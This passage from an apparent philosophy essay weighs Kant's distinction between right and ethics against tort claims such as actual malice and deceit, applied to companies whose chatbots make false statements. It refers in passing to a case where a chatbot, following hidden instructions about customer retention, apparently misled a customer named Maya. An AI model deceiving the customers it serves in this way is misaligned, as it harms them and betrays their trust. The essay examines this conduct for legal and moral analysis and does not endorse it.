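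The courts made no finding of intention in these cases, but that doesn't clear the companies of using people either. No one asked the courts to decide whether a company had adopted a plan that depended on false beliefs. Walters came closest when he alleged actual malice, but even publishing something one knows to be false isn't the same as using someone. A gossip may repeat a story he knows is untrue out of spite towards the person it describes, and want nothing from the listener.

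In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:230), Kant says that right, the part of morality that courts can enforce, concerns how one person's outward choices affect another's freedom, regardless of the ends that people have in mind. If someone buys goods from a merchant, for example, whether the buyer will profit from them is legally irrelevant. A finding of liability can therefore be correct by Kant's standards and still leave open what the Formula of Humanity implies about the defendant's maxim.

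Courts do sometimes examine what a speaker knew and wanted. In common-law countries, they do so when a claimant sues for deceit, which roughly requires that the defendant made a false statement knowingly or recklessly and meant the claimant to act on it. This claim is harder to prove, so Maya would have little reason to choose it if she only wanted her money back. If she did, her lawyers could ask for the chatbot's hidden instructions, the manager's emails about customer retention, the complaints log and the results of the engineers' reruns. In the instruction case, those documents might well show that the manager used her.
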